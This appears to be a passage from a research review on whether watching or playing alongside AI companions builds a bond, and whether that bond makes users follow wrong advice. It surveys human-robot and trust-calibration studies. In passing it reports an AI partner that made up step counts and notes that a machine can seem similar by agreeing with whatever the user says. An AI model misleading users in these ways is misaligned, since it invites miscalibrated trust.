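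Rennung and Göritz provide some evidence that a shared group label does not fully explain the closeness people feel after watching something together. Before the film, they asked all the students to imagine working for the same company and to wear a name tag in its colours. Sharing a screen increased closeness even though every student already had this group identity. But the researchers acknowledge that the effect might not appear without such an identity.

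### When the partner fails

No partner failed in any of these experiments. The people sorting letters never saw each other's scores, the film viewers had no task to fail, and the rejected students had another group to blame. For future experiments, Wolf and colleagues proposed telling some pairs they had succeeded, others that they had failed, and the rest nothing. That would be informative, but participants could still blame themselves or the task. A closer test for an assistant would make one partner clearly responsible for the bad result and compare pairs who had attended together with pairs who had not.

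Wolf and Tomasello's theory gives some reason to expect failure to matter. They argue that as forests shrank and competition from other species grew, early humans came to depend on food they could get only by working together. They then needed partners who could coordinate with them and would not desert them. When two people share an experience and each knows that the other knows it, this common ground helps them predict each other's behaviour, and neither can later claim to have misunderstood the plan. On this account, shared experiences make people feel closer partly because they let each person assess the other's competence and motivation as a cooperator. The common ground also makes later cooperation easier.

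If that is right, the bond is partly a judgement of competence, and a partner who keeps blundering should lose affection. This would count against the first premise in the case of an AI assistant. But the competence in question is skill at cooperating, which includes noticing what the other person is attending to and responding appropriately. An assistant that picks up on a joke in a television series shows some of that skill, but it may still be wrong about drug interactions.

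Motivation also complicates the prediction. People often forgive a friend who gave bad directions while trying to help. Users might likewise stay fond of a companion that seems eager to help, although its errors would do just as much harm.

Partners who lose a game together share a disappointment, and shared disappointment seems to have brought the rejected students closer. But if one partner caused the loss, the other also has a reason to pull away. The experiments on similarity can't show which effect is larger. Research on a robot that fails addresses the question more directly, and is discussed below with the evidence on following wrong advice.

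The result may also depend on whether the user notices who was at fault. In a fast game, a player who dies because the companion missed an enemy can easily blame bad luck.

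## Whether the effect carries over to screens and machines

In most of the bonding experiments described so far, the partners were people in the same room. An AI companion is not a person, and it is usually a voice or text on a device. The argument's second premise is that attending to something together with an AI still creates a bond. This premise could be false if bonding requires the partner to be physically present or human.

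Whether the effect carries over depends largely on what a co-attender has to be. It may have to actually perceive what the user perceives, or feel something in response, or users may only need the impression that something is following along with them. Products can create that impression fairly easily, so if that impression is enough, the premise will hold for many products.

### Silent partners on a video call

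The strongest evidence against the premise comes from a study that used human partners rather than machines. *Online experience sharing without explicit social interaction does not foster social bonding* (Wolf and Dotson, 2025) moved the in-person experiments to Zoom. Participants aged 18 to 30 watched a short silent film about animals, with the faces of one or three other people displayed above it. These partners were recordings, timed to nod or give a thumbs-up when the experimenter asked everyone a question.

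The experimenter told some participants that everyone on the call was watching the film, and their partners kept looking at the screen. The experimenter told the others that people would watch one at a time, and their partners looked at their phones. Participants could not talk to their partners, who kept their faces neutral throughout.

Afterwards, participants answered eight questions about each partner, nearly the same as those in the letter-sorting experiment. With one partner, the average was 45.9 out of 100 if the partner had watched the film and 46.6 if the partner had looked at a phone. With three partners, the averages were 44.9 and 43.0. Wolf and Dotson also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The ratio was 5.28 to 1 in favour of the two conditions being practically equivalent, which statisticians usually call moderate evidence.

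This result is serious evidence against the premise, because the researchers tried to copy designs that had worked in person. They analysed only 144 of the 225 people they tested, excluding the others mainly for inattention or for not noticing what their partners were doing. Those who remained knew whether the experience was shared, which should have made an effect easier to find.

The study doesn't rule out a small effect, however. A rough calculation from the published ranges puts the true difference between 3 points in the wrong direction and 4.5 points in the expected one, a range that includes the 3.3-point effect from the letter-sorting experiment. It is safer to conclude that silent co-watching on a video call creates little closeness than that it creates none.

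Wolf and Dotson think a video call removes the signs that an experience is shared. People can't see a partner's screen, so a partner who seems to be watching the film may be reading email. Faces are too small to show exactly where someone is looking. Eye contact is impossible because the camera and the image of the other person's eyes are in different places. Participants had been told that their partners were watching, but they saw little during the call to confirm it.

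### What conversation adds

An AI companion that comments on a television series gives the user much more evidence of attention than a silent face does. It is hard to make a good remark about a plot twist just after it happens without following the plot. Wolf and Dotson point out that people can communicate successfully about something only if they are attending to it, so conversation could restore the effect that the silent call lacked.

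In an online experiment by Mahaphanit and Chang (2023), groups watched a reality show and talked in a group chat. Participants felt closer to group members who had seen the same video as they had, even though they did not know that some had seen a different one. They also felt more connected to people who answered their messages quickly.

Everyone believed they were watching the same show, so that belief can't explain why they felt closer to some members than to others. The difference probably arose in the chat, where people who had seen the same video would have had more similar things to say. The link between quick replies and closeness is harder to interpret, because people who like each other may also reply sooner. If speed itself creates connection, language models have an advantage, since they can answer within seconds at any hour.

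But conversation can create closeness without any shared attention, so users might like a companion that chats about a series only because of the chatting. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing a companion that comments on what the user is watching with one that talks just as warmly and promptly about something else. The studies of machines described below do not make that comparison.

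Conversation beforehand may also change how people respond to what they watch with a machine. MediaCat's *People prefer TV ads when watching with AI* describes an experiment in which people made small talk for one or three minutes with either Amazon's voice assistant Alexa or a human, then watched football with that companion. People found the adverts more arousing and less irritating after the longer chat with Alexa, but the length of the chat made no difference to those with a human companion. Alexa could discuss only films, so comments on the match are very unlikely to explain its effect on viewers. The reported results concern the adverts and do not show that anyone became fonder of Alexa.

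Closeness also depends on what the partner says about the shared experience. In *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans*, participants and a humanlike robot looked at ambiguous images and each reported what they saw. The robot's interpretation matched the participant's for none, 60% or all of the images. The more often it matched, the closer participants felt to the robot. Both looked at the same images in every condition, so this result concerns similarity rather than shared attention. It fits evidence from human pairs that people feel closer to someone who seems similar. A machine can seem similar simply by agreeing with whatever the user says first.

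### Machines that follow a person's attention

Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018), in *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, came closer to testing joint attention with a machine. They showed 32 people pairs of objects on a screen, with a picture of a robot's face in the middle. Participants decided which object they preferred and, at a signal, looked at it. An eye tracker detected the movement, and 300 milliseconds later the robot looked at either the same object or the other one.

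Participants met two robots with identical faces, "Jimmy" and "Dylan". Jimmy looked at the object the participant had chosen on 80% of trials, and Dylan on only 20%. Participants looked back at Jimmy sooner, after about 1.5 seconds compared with 1.8 for Dylan, and rated Jimmy more human-like. They also rated Jimmy slightly more likeable, with a median score of 18 against 17.5, but this difference is fragile because it reached significance only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.046).

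When asked which robot they would rather meet again, 18 people chose Jimmy and 12 chose Dylan. Those who chose Jimmy often described it as more cooperative, pleasant and reliable. Neither robot had done anything except move its eyes, so at least some participants judged reliability from behaviour that showed only where the robot was looking.

However, Dylan usually looked at the object the participant had rejected, which could easily seem like disagreement as well as a failure to share attention. Willemse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by comparing on-screen characters that followed the participant's gaze with characters that explored the scene independently. People still found the followers more pleasant, but the effects on trustworthiness and closeness were weaker. Some of the apparent benefit of joint attention may therefore come from not seeming to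 contradict the participant.

*Robotic experience companionship in music listening and video watching* (Hoffman, Bauman and Vanunu, 2016) reports two older experiments that were closer to ordinary entertainment. In one, 67 students each listened alone to three songs through a desktop loudspeaker about the size of a small animal. The speaker moved to the beat for some students, moved out of time for others, and stayed still for the rest. The experimenters never called it a robot.

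The robot's movement made students feel that it was listening with them. It also made them like the songs more and rate the robot higher on qualities such as warmth and friendliness. In the second experiment, 91 people watched a video. Those who usually watched with others enjoyed it more with the robot present, but those who usually watched alone did not. People again had a better impression of the robot when it responded to the video.

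These experiments concern shared attention more directly than most research on AI companions, because the robot did not converse with anyone. But a moving loudspeaker is livelier than a still one, and people may have liked the robot because it moved rather than because they thought it was listening. A robot that visibly responded to something other than the music would have been a better comparison. The version that moved out of time might have provided that comparison, but 22 of the 23 people assigned to it thought it was moving to the beat.

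### Whether the machine has to perceive anything

That mistake suggests that people can feel a machine is sharing their experience even when its responses fit only roughly. Two recent systems for watching sport take this further, since neither machine watched the match. The first, *CompanionCast* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), provides three artificial football fans, each with a different voice: a passionate supporter, an analyst and a comedian who backs the other team. Language models write their remarks from text captions covering the previous minute of play, and the system uses labels from an existing dataset to identify when something important has happened.

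The second is a small humanoid robot that celebrates or protests without speaking. El-Helou and Pan's *Event-Aligned Social Robotic Co-Viewing for Sports* reports three pilot studies of it. In one, a human operator chose the robot's gestures. In the other two, the language model GPT-4 read a written list of events in a recorded basketball game and chose a gesture, or none, for each event. The researchers checked the choices and matched the timing to the video by hand.

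Viewers still felt that these machines were sharing the match with them. Both people who tried the artificial fans gave them 4 out of 5 for a sense of company. People who watched with the robot rated how far they and the robot shared a reaction to the game, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two groups' averages were 5.4 and 5.0, slightly below the 6.0 and 5.7 they gave their human companions.

These numbers are useful mainly as illustrations. The abstract of *CompanionCast* reports a significant improvement in social presence, but two participants are too few to support that claim. El-Helou and Pan tested groups of six and five people, and one person alone. They always introduced the robot in the second half of the game, when sport often becomes more exciting anyway. Some measures of enjoyment rose in the groups, but the lone viewer's pleasure fell from 5.2 to 4.8. That viewer's situation was the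 closest to an evening with an AI companion, but a single person's result can't be generalised.

Even so, the pilots contrast with the silent video call, in which partners on Zoom appeared to watch attentively but showed no reaction, and participants felt no closer to them. The sports companions in the pilots had not watched anything, but they reacted at the right moments and viewers felt accompanied. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, and feeling accompanied is not the same as forming a bond. But if the pattern holds, visible, well-timed reactions matter more to the user than what the machine perceives.

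Sutskova and Senju found that a virtual companion on a video call temporarily improved people's performance on cognitive tasks, whether or not it was observing them. This finding is about performance, not liking, but it is another case in which a companion's presence affected people even when it wasn't paying attention to them.

Badly timed reactions could have the opposite effect. A companion that laughs before the punchline, or congratulates a player who has just died, shows it isn't following. The low scores in *CoPlay*, the test of game companions described earlier, suggest that current models often misjudge such situations. Users may therefore lose the impression of shared attention fairly often, at least in fast games.

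### What changes when people know it is a machine

Most people who use an AI companion know it is an AI, so we can't assume that results from people who believed they had a human partner apply to them. Theories of how people respond to machines differ on how much this knowledge matters. According to one, a few humanlike cues are enough to make people treat a computer as they would a person. Another predicts that automatic reactions will be the same either way, but deliberate ones will be stronger when people believe they are dealing with a human.

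*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It combined 468 results from 146 studies in which people interacted with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. On average, people found the agents less likeable and less competent than the humans, and had a weaker sense of being with someone. But ratings of rapport, empathy, enjoyment and willingness to interact again were similar for both.

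The gap in likeability was large in games but too small to detect in interactions that were mainly about communication, or when the agent and the human looked alike. Game companions may therefore start at more of a disadvantage than chatbots. This inference is tentative because the "games" in such research are often short laboratory tasks, and the studies date from 2003 to 2024. Many used scripted characters or systems secretly run by a human, which are very different from a current language model.

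The review also addresses a slightly different question. Zhou and colleagues compared machines with people, but testing the premise requires comparing shared and unshared experiences with the same machine. Someone may like a human better than a machine in general and still grow fonder of the machine by watching television with it.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two overlapping experiments that separated what the partner was from what participants believed it was. Across the two, 492 students in Germany answered a series of questions online, reading a partner's answer to each question after giving their own. The method encourages people to reveal more and more about themselves. Some students got small-talk questions and others got more personal ones.

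The 322 students in the first experiment all believed that their partner was human. They rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. After the personal questions, the average rating was 4.48 for answers written by a language model and 3.85 for answers written by people. After small talk, the human answers scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance. The model's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and students felt closer to partners who disclosed more in this way.

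The second experiment, with 334 participants, included the students from the first who had discussed the personal questions. This time some students were told their partner was an AI, though half of them were reading human answers. Average closeness was 3.72 among students who believed they had an AI partner and 4.17 among those who believed they had a human one. But students who knew they were reading an AI's answers still felt about one point closer to it at the end than they had after three introductory questions.

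Kleinert and colleagues had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner read what the students wrote. The students still felt closer to their partners, which is further evidence that a bond can begin without the machine perceiving the user. However, these results concern disclosure, in this case fifteen minutes of talk about friendship or regret, and they leave open whether watching a film with a machine would also create some closeness.

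Two features of the design could make the label effect misleading. The AI answers came from PaLM 2, a Google model that was already old when the paper appeared, so a newer one might do better. The researchers had also told the model to write as invented students with biographies. Participants who knew their partner was an AI were therefore reading about an invented life, which may have put some of them off. An assistant that spoke as itself would avoid that problem, though it would have less to disclose.

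### A partner that stays for months

The experiments above lasted minutes, whereas users of AI companions can build a shared history over weeks or months. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) studied 280 students in Switzerland for three months. They randomly assigned each student to try to walk 10,000 steps a day alone, with another student, or with one of two versions of an AI partner called Alex, which differed only in appearance. Participants with a partner could see that partner's progress and exchange messages.

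Everyone with an AI partner knew that Alex was an AI. The language model GPT-4o wrote Alex's messages and made up step counts that would give the participant a suitable challenge. If 24 hours passed without a conversation, Alex sent a message at 1 p.m.

Once a month, participants rated their bond with their partner from 1 to 7, using statements such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me." The average was between about 4.0 and 4.5 for Alex and 2.5 to 2.7 for human partners. Human partners, however, gave participants a stronger sense that someone was there. The evidence for this second difference is less certain because the paper reports its p-value as 0.059 in the text but 0.018 in a table.

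The AI's lead is easy to overinterpret. Many of the human pairs hardly spoke. One participant said neither partner had made the first move, and another felt rejected after getting curt replies, so the experiment compared a machine that wrote regularly with strangers who often didn't. The midpoint of the scale is also 4, which means that people with an AI partner were on average close to neutral about the bond, while people with a human partner mostly denied having one. The comparison covers only about 95 people who completed all three questionnaires, and people who disliked their partner may have been more likely to drop out.

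The monthly ratings of the bond changed only slightly between the first month and the third, and the change did not differ reliably between human and AI partners. Any closeness to Alex had mostly formed by the end of the first month. This counts against the idea that a bond with a machine keeps growing as the shared history gets longer, at least when that history consists of step counts and short messages. The bond might grow more with a companion that can recall a whole television series.

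Participants were also aware of what Alex could not share. One called its step counts "arbitrary numbers" because nobody was walking, and another found it hard to feel in competition with something virtual. Watching television may be easier to share with an AI, because it can show that it has followed the plot by making sensible comments.

The trial also bears on whether a co-attender must be able to feel. Silacci and colleagues cite earlier research in which people valued AI companions for being available and not judging them, but did not see the relationship as fully real because the companions could not care in return. Several participants took a similar view. One described Alex as supporting her walking "but nothing more", and another said that, despite its kind words, it was not a friend. Knowing that a machine doesn't care seems to limit the bond for some people without preventing it.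 A few participants said they had grown closer to Alex over time, and some of them had asked it for advice.

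## How a bond differs from trust, and when trust is miscalibrated

Some of the students who felt closer to Alex asked it for advice. The bond may have made them rely on it more, or they may have asked because its earlier suggestions had helped. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure separately how fond users are of a partner, how competent they think it is and how competent it really is. Closeness scales that include an item on trust can't do this.

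### Cognitive and affective trust

The distinction between cognitive and affective trust draws heavily on workplace research. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) had 194 managers and professionals rate 11 statements about particular colleagues on a scale of 1 to 7. In his account, affective trust is mutual and rests on two people's care and concern for each other. One cognitive statement was that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt their competence, and one affective statement was that both people would feel a sense of loss if a transfer separated them.

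The two scores correlated at 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who trusted a colleague in one way usually trusted them in the other. But supervisors' ratings of the same colleagues' performance correlated at 0.40 with cognitive trust and only 0.18 with affective trust. Affective trust therefore seems a poorer guide to job performance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the supervisors and managers may both have based their ratings on a colleague's reputation in the office. Cognitive trust was also almost unrelated to the colleagues' own reports of how reliably they worked, though most rated themselves highly.

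McAllister expected affective trust to grow out of cognitive trust, since people want some evidence that a colleague is dependable before they invest emotionally. He suggested that mature affective trust may no longer depend on cognitive trust, because people explain away a trusted colleague's failures. He surveyed people only once, so he couldn't test this. With an AI companion, affective trust could easily come first, as in the opening example, where a month of company comes before the first question about medicines.

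Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, doubt that the usual questionnaires separate the two kinds of trust. They argue that the items on affective trust mostly capture beliefs about a relationship rather than feelings. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis of work teams in which the two kinds correlated at 0.76. With a correlation that high, a questionnaire will often fail to show which kind of trust has changed. The correlation doesn't prove that the two are the same, since competent colleagues may also tend to be considerate.

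A bond also differs from affective trust. Someone can adore a cat but suspect it would be just as happy with the neighbours, or feel safe with a nurse they don't much like. McAllister's statement about a sense of loss is closer to a measure of a bond.

### Why good intentions are not enough

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats trust as a single thing, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. It names three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, *benevolence* is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and *integrity* is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. Belief in a partner's ability is close to cognitive trust, and belief in its benevolence is close to affective trust.

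Ability in one domain is weak evidence of ability in another. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a technical expert whom a company would trust to do analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence carries over more easily. If an AI companion means well while watching television with a user, it presumably still means well when she asks about painkillers.

One could argue that a bond is a sensible reason to trust someone more. People rarely grow close to someone who wishes them harm, so a bond is fair evidence of good intentions, which have some bearing on accuracy. A friend who cares about you is more likely to double-check an answer, admit ignorance or send you to a pharmacist. On this view, a user who follows her companion's advice more readily after a month together is responding sensibly to what she has learned.

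Between people, a partner who means well is less likely to deceive, but caring about someone doesn't supply the knowledge needed to help them. Mayer and colleagues describe a well-intentioned mentor who doesn't know who in the organisation should be told what, and so could seriously harm the career he is trying to help. A devoted friend who misremembers a drug interaction will still pass on the mistake.

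With an AI companion, the evidence of good intentions is weaker too. McAllister suggests that people infer care from behaviour that someone seems to have chosen, rather than behaviour that their role requires. A friend who gives up an evening to watch a series has chosen to do so, whereas a companion app will watch with any customer who opens it. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people trust machines, Lee and See (2004) treat the purpose for which designers developed a system as the counterpart of benevolence. A user won't learn much about her companion's purpose from a pleasant month together.

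Mayer and colleagues also hypothesize that perceived benevolence affects trust more as a relationship develops, because people learn about each other's motives gradually. If this holds for AI companions, long-term users will give more weight to perceived benevolence, which can't establish whether an answer is correct.

### Bond and trust as separate dimensions

Researchers often treat a high trust score as a sign that a person has a good relationship with a robot. Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, calls this a category error. Khan describes trust as a judgement about whether a robot will perform reliably, which one conspicuous failure can lower a lot. A bond builds slowly through repeated pleasant contact. People also show a bond physically, by standing closer to the robot, moving more in time with it and being calmer in its presence.

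If bond and trust can vary separately, there are four combinations. Khan calls low levels of both *avoidance*, trust without a bond *functional*, a bond without trust *dependence*, and high levels of both *symbiosis*, which is the ideal.

Khan describes the two dimensions as independent but also argues that a bond cushions trust. A mistake by a familiar robot feels less threatening, and the user weighs it against a long history of good experiences. This is a possible mechanism for the third premise. Khan presents this effect mainly as an advantage because it lets a relationship survive occasional errors, but it would keep trust too high in a robot that fails often. The physiological part of the argument comes from research on bonds between living partners. Khan knows of no long-term study that has measured physiological signs of a bond in robot users together with a validated trust scale.

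One of Khan's examples of dependence is Luka, a robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. In *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) interviewed 19 families four years after the families had taken part in a study of Luka. The children, by then aged 7 to 10, no longer needed the robot's help, but 18 of the families had kept it. One boy became very upset when the battery ran out and cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" Khan concludes that the bond continued after the robot had stopped being useful.

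The interviews are good evidence of a bond in many of these homes, but they don't show low trust. Zhao and McEwen did not measure trust, and the children had outgrown picture books, but Luka had not become worse at reading them. The families also had several reasons for keeping the robot. Twelve described an emotional attachment, 11 valued it as a keepsake, and 14 had made it part of household routines, such as playing music or reading to younger siblings. The family that gave it away was moving to a smaller apartment, and the mother thought her daughter had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. The interviews show that affection can outlast need, which is a weaker finding than affection surviving distrust.

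Khan's example of trust without a bond is a robot vacuum cleaner. The example isn't perfect, because research that Zhao and McEwen cite found that some owners named their Roombas and came to regard them as part of the family. But an owner who feels no such attachment can trust hers just as much to clean the floor.

A loved but unreliable brother is the opposite case. His sister may be devoted to him and sure he would never hurt her, but still book a taxi to the airport because he has twice forgotten to pick her up. She has a strong bond with him and high affective trust, but low cognitive trust in him to give her a lift. If he really is that forgetful, her trust is well calibrated.

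A companion that has no task is harder to classify. Some care homes keep PARO, a robotic seal, for residents with dementia. Khan notes that residents talk to it and are distressed when it is gone, although it performs no function that they could judge as reliable or unreliable. Giving comfort is arguably a function, and PARO may be very reliable at it, but a resident who finds the seal comforting has learned nothing about whether to trust a machine with her medication.

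Khan's two dimensions both describe the user, so they leave out how reliable the robot is. Khan's example of the harmful form of dependence is an older person who takes a robot's reminders at face value when it can no longer give them properly. She presumably still trusts the reminders, so the two dimensions would put her under symbiosis, the supposed ideal, even though the robot is unreliable. She is also the kind of user the argument is about, and researchers can identify her only by checking the robot's performance.

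People can also rely on an unreliable machine without having bonded with it. In an experiment Khan cites, all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half of them had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

### How to measure calibration

Lee and See describe two kinds of miscalibrated trust. *Overtrust* exceeds a system's capabilities, and *distrust* falls short of them. In one case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

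Lee and See also say that trust has good *resolution* if it differs clearly between a capable system and a poor one, and high *functional specificity* if it attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. The sore-backed woman's trust would lack functional specificity if good game tips made her much more confident in the assistant's answers about drug interactions. A bond could plausibly encourage this, because people feel close to a companion as a whole, not to its knowledge of one subject.

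A trusting person can still be well calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

Later researchers have measured calibration through behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring this ability requires two figures, the percentage of correct advice a person follows and the percentage of incorrect advice they follow. Rejecting correct advice is *underreliance*, the counterpart of overreliance.

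It isn't always clear whether someone has followed advice. If a user already believes that a painkiller is safe and the assistant agrees, we can't tell from her decision to take it whether she relied on the assistant. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records a person's decision before and after the advice, and measures reliance only when the first decision and the advice conflict.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combine the two follow-rates using signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Suppose each answer strikes the user as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones are convincing too. She follows every answer that is convincing enough to pass her threshold. Her *sensitivity*, *d′*, is how much more convincing she finds the average right answer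 than the average wrong one, in standard deviations. Her *bias*, *c*, describes where she sets the threshold. It is negative if she tends to follow advice and positive if she tends to reject it.

If *H* is the follow-rate on right answers and *F* is the follow-rate on wrong ones, the formulas are:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who follows right and wrong answers equally often has a sensitivity of 0, whether she follows nearly all of them or hardly any.

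The formulas don't work at 0% or 100%, where *z* is infinite. This is a practical problem in tests with few wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the total. A user who followed all five wrong answers in a test would then have a rate of 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's judgement, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply a sensitivity of only about 0.4 and a clear bias towards rejecting advice. The AI was right in roughly 62% of the disagreements, while people's final answers were right in about 52%, so they would have done better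 by always adopting the AI's answer. A bond that made them more willing to follow the AI might have helped. But several of these systems were specialised classifiers, and people may treat a companion's advice differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 questions, each with two possible answers. She either follows its answer or chooses the other one, so she is correct when she follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, and she follows its right answers with probability *H* and its wrong answers with probability *F*, her accuracy is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

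At first she follows 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. She then bonds with the assistant and lowers her threshold, but remains just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If she now follows 90% of the right answers, she follows about 57% of the wrong ones at the same sensitivity. The table shows the results for two assistants, and a third case in which her sensitivity also falls. All the follow-rates are invented for illustration.

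| User | Follows right answers | Follows wrong answers | Sensitivity | Her accuracy if the assistant is right 70% of the time | Her accuracy if the assistant is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 74% | 68% |
| Bond changes bias only | 90% | 57% | 1.1 | 76% | 62% |
| Bond also lowers sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 0.8 | 72% | 54% |

With the better assistant, the change in bias leads her to follow 7 more right answers and about 5 more wrong ones. She overrelies on the assistant more than before but makes fewer mistakes overall. With the worse assistant, she follows only 4 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones, so her accuracy falls from 68% to 62%. The change in bias would neither raise nor lower her accuracy if the assistant were right about 64% of the time.

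An assistant that is right on only 40% of two-option questions does worse than random guessing. That would be unusual across a whole subject, but it could happen on questions where a common misconception leads to the wrong answer. With more than two options, the user could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one, so her accuracy would be lower.

The bond changes her threshold by the same amount with both assistants. With the better assistant, the new threshold happens to be almost exactly the best one for her sensitivity. With the worse assistant, she was already too trusting before the bond formed. At her best threshold for that assistant, she would follow about 57% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 72%. To be well calibrated, she would need a different threshold for each assistant, and a bond that forms equally easily with both gives her no reason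 to use different ones.

These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the companion wrongly tells the woman that a painkiller is safe with her blood thinner, following the advice could cause serious bleeding. Rejecting a correct answer might lead only to a phone call or a few more hours of back pain. Even with the better assistant, the change in bias harms the user overall if following a wrong answer is more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

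A bond might also make her less critical. If she reads the answers less carefully, or makes excuses for those that sound odd, she might follow 70% of the wrong answers while still following 90% of the right ones. Her accuracy with the better assistant would then drop to 72%, lower than before the bond. A researcher who looked only at right answers would find that she followed 90% of them whether or not her sensitivity had fallen.

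Neither greater reliance nor affection is therefore miscalibration in itself. The woman with the sore back can love her companion and follow its game tips without checking them, yet still check its medical advice with a pharmacist. Checking helps her reject wrong answers that she could not have recognised herself. If checking led her to follow 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones, she would decide correctly 90% of the time with either assistant.

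## Whether closeness makes people follow wrong advice

The third premise is that bonding with an assistant makes users rely more on its advice. A proper test would vary how close people feel to an adviser, give them some advice that the researchers know is wrong, and record whether they follow it. Many studies only ask people how much they trust the adviser. Some record whether people follow advice, but few of those include wrong advice. The experiment that comes closest to testing the whole argument used a robot dog.

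### A robot dog that searched badly

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 80 students to decipher a short code with the help of a four-legged robot. Ten cubes were hidden around an outdoor area 30 metres square, and five carried symbols the student needed. The student and the robot took turns looking for a cube.

Each student met a robot that was either competent or incompetent, and either attentive or inattentive. The competent robot found useful cubes. The incompetent one found only one useful cube all game, and otherwise found nothing or stopped beside a useless cube. During the student's turns, the attentive robot followed close behind. It ran and hopped when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive robot kept its distance and did not react. The attentive robot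 would have seemed to the student to be sharing the search, so this is a fairly close match for shared attention.

The second task was a set of nine puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one shape missing. The robot recommended one of four possible answers by walking up to it and standing beside it, and students had to wait for this recommendation before answering. The robot was right on the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong on five of the other six. Nobody told the students whether its answers, or their own, were correct.

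Manor and colleagues then calculated how often students had chosen the same wrong answer as the robot. Neither competence nor attentiveness had a detectable effect by itself, but the effect of each depended on the other (F = 4.61, p = 0.035). Students whose robot had searched well followed its wrong answers about equally often whether it had been attentive or not. Students whose robot had searched badly followed more of its wrong answers if it had been attentive, about as many as students whose robot had searched well.

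The same pattern was stronger in a questionnaire on cognitive trust (F = 12.96, p < 0.001). Judging by these figures, the interaction explained about 15% of the variation in reported trust that the other factors did not, compared with about 6% for the puzzle answers. Attentiveness also had a larger overall effect on cognitive trust than competence did, although the questionnaire was meant to measure confidence in the robot's ability.

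Attentiveness seems to have stopped a robot's poor performance from lowering people's reliance on it, but it did not raise reliance above the level seen with a competent robot. This is a problem for calibration because people should rely less on a robot that performs poorly.

The experiment also helps answer the earlier question of whether people cool towards a partner who is clearly to blame for a failure. Students reported more affective trust in the attentive robot than in the inattentive one (an average of 3.5 out of 7, compared with 2.4). How well the robot searched made no detectable difference to this trust. In interviews, 75% of students with the attentive but incompetent robot described a strong sense of collaboration, compared with 15% of those whose robot was both inattentive and incompetent. So the warmer feelings seem to have lasted despite the robot's mistakes, at least in a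 short game where mistakes had little consequence. But 3.5 is below the midpoint of the scale, and the questionnaires did not specifically measure a bond.

### Other explanations for the dog's influence

The evidence on behaviour is borderline. Each group had about 20 students, and the crucial comparison, between the attentive and inattentive versions of the incompetent robot, gave a p-value of 0.05. Students saw only five wrong recommendations each, so each one changed a student's score by 20 percentage points. The later puzzles were hard, so some students would also have chosen the robot's wrong answer on their own. That should have affected all four groups equally, but it makes a real difference harder to measure.

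Manor and colleagues analysed only the wrong recommendations. Without knowing how often students followed the right ones, we can't tell whether attentiveness changed students' bias or their sensitivity, as defined in the previous section.

A more serious problem is that the attentive robot's reactions also showed skill. It celebrated at useful cubes and drooped at useless ones, so it evidently could tell them apart, even in the version that searched badly. A student could reasonably conclude that it understood the symbols but was poor at finding cubes. The inattentive robot did not show this understanding. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from a sensible inference about skill rather than from closeness. A robot that followed the student closely without reacting to the cubes would have helped to separate the two explanations.

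The attentive version also combined several behaviours, including following, staying close, celebrating and showing disappointment, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A researcher hidden inside the building controlled the robot, so its timing depended on human judgement. Before each task, the researchers warned students that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes. This warning may have made the robot's failures easier to excuse, though it should also have made students more careful about the puzzles.

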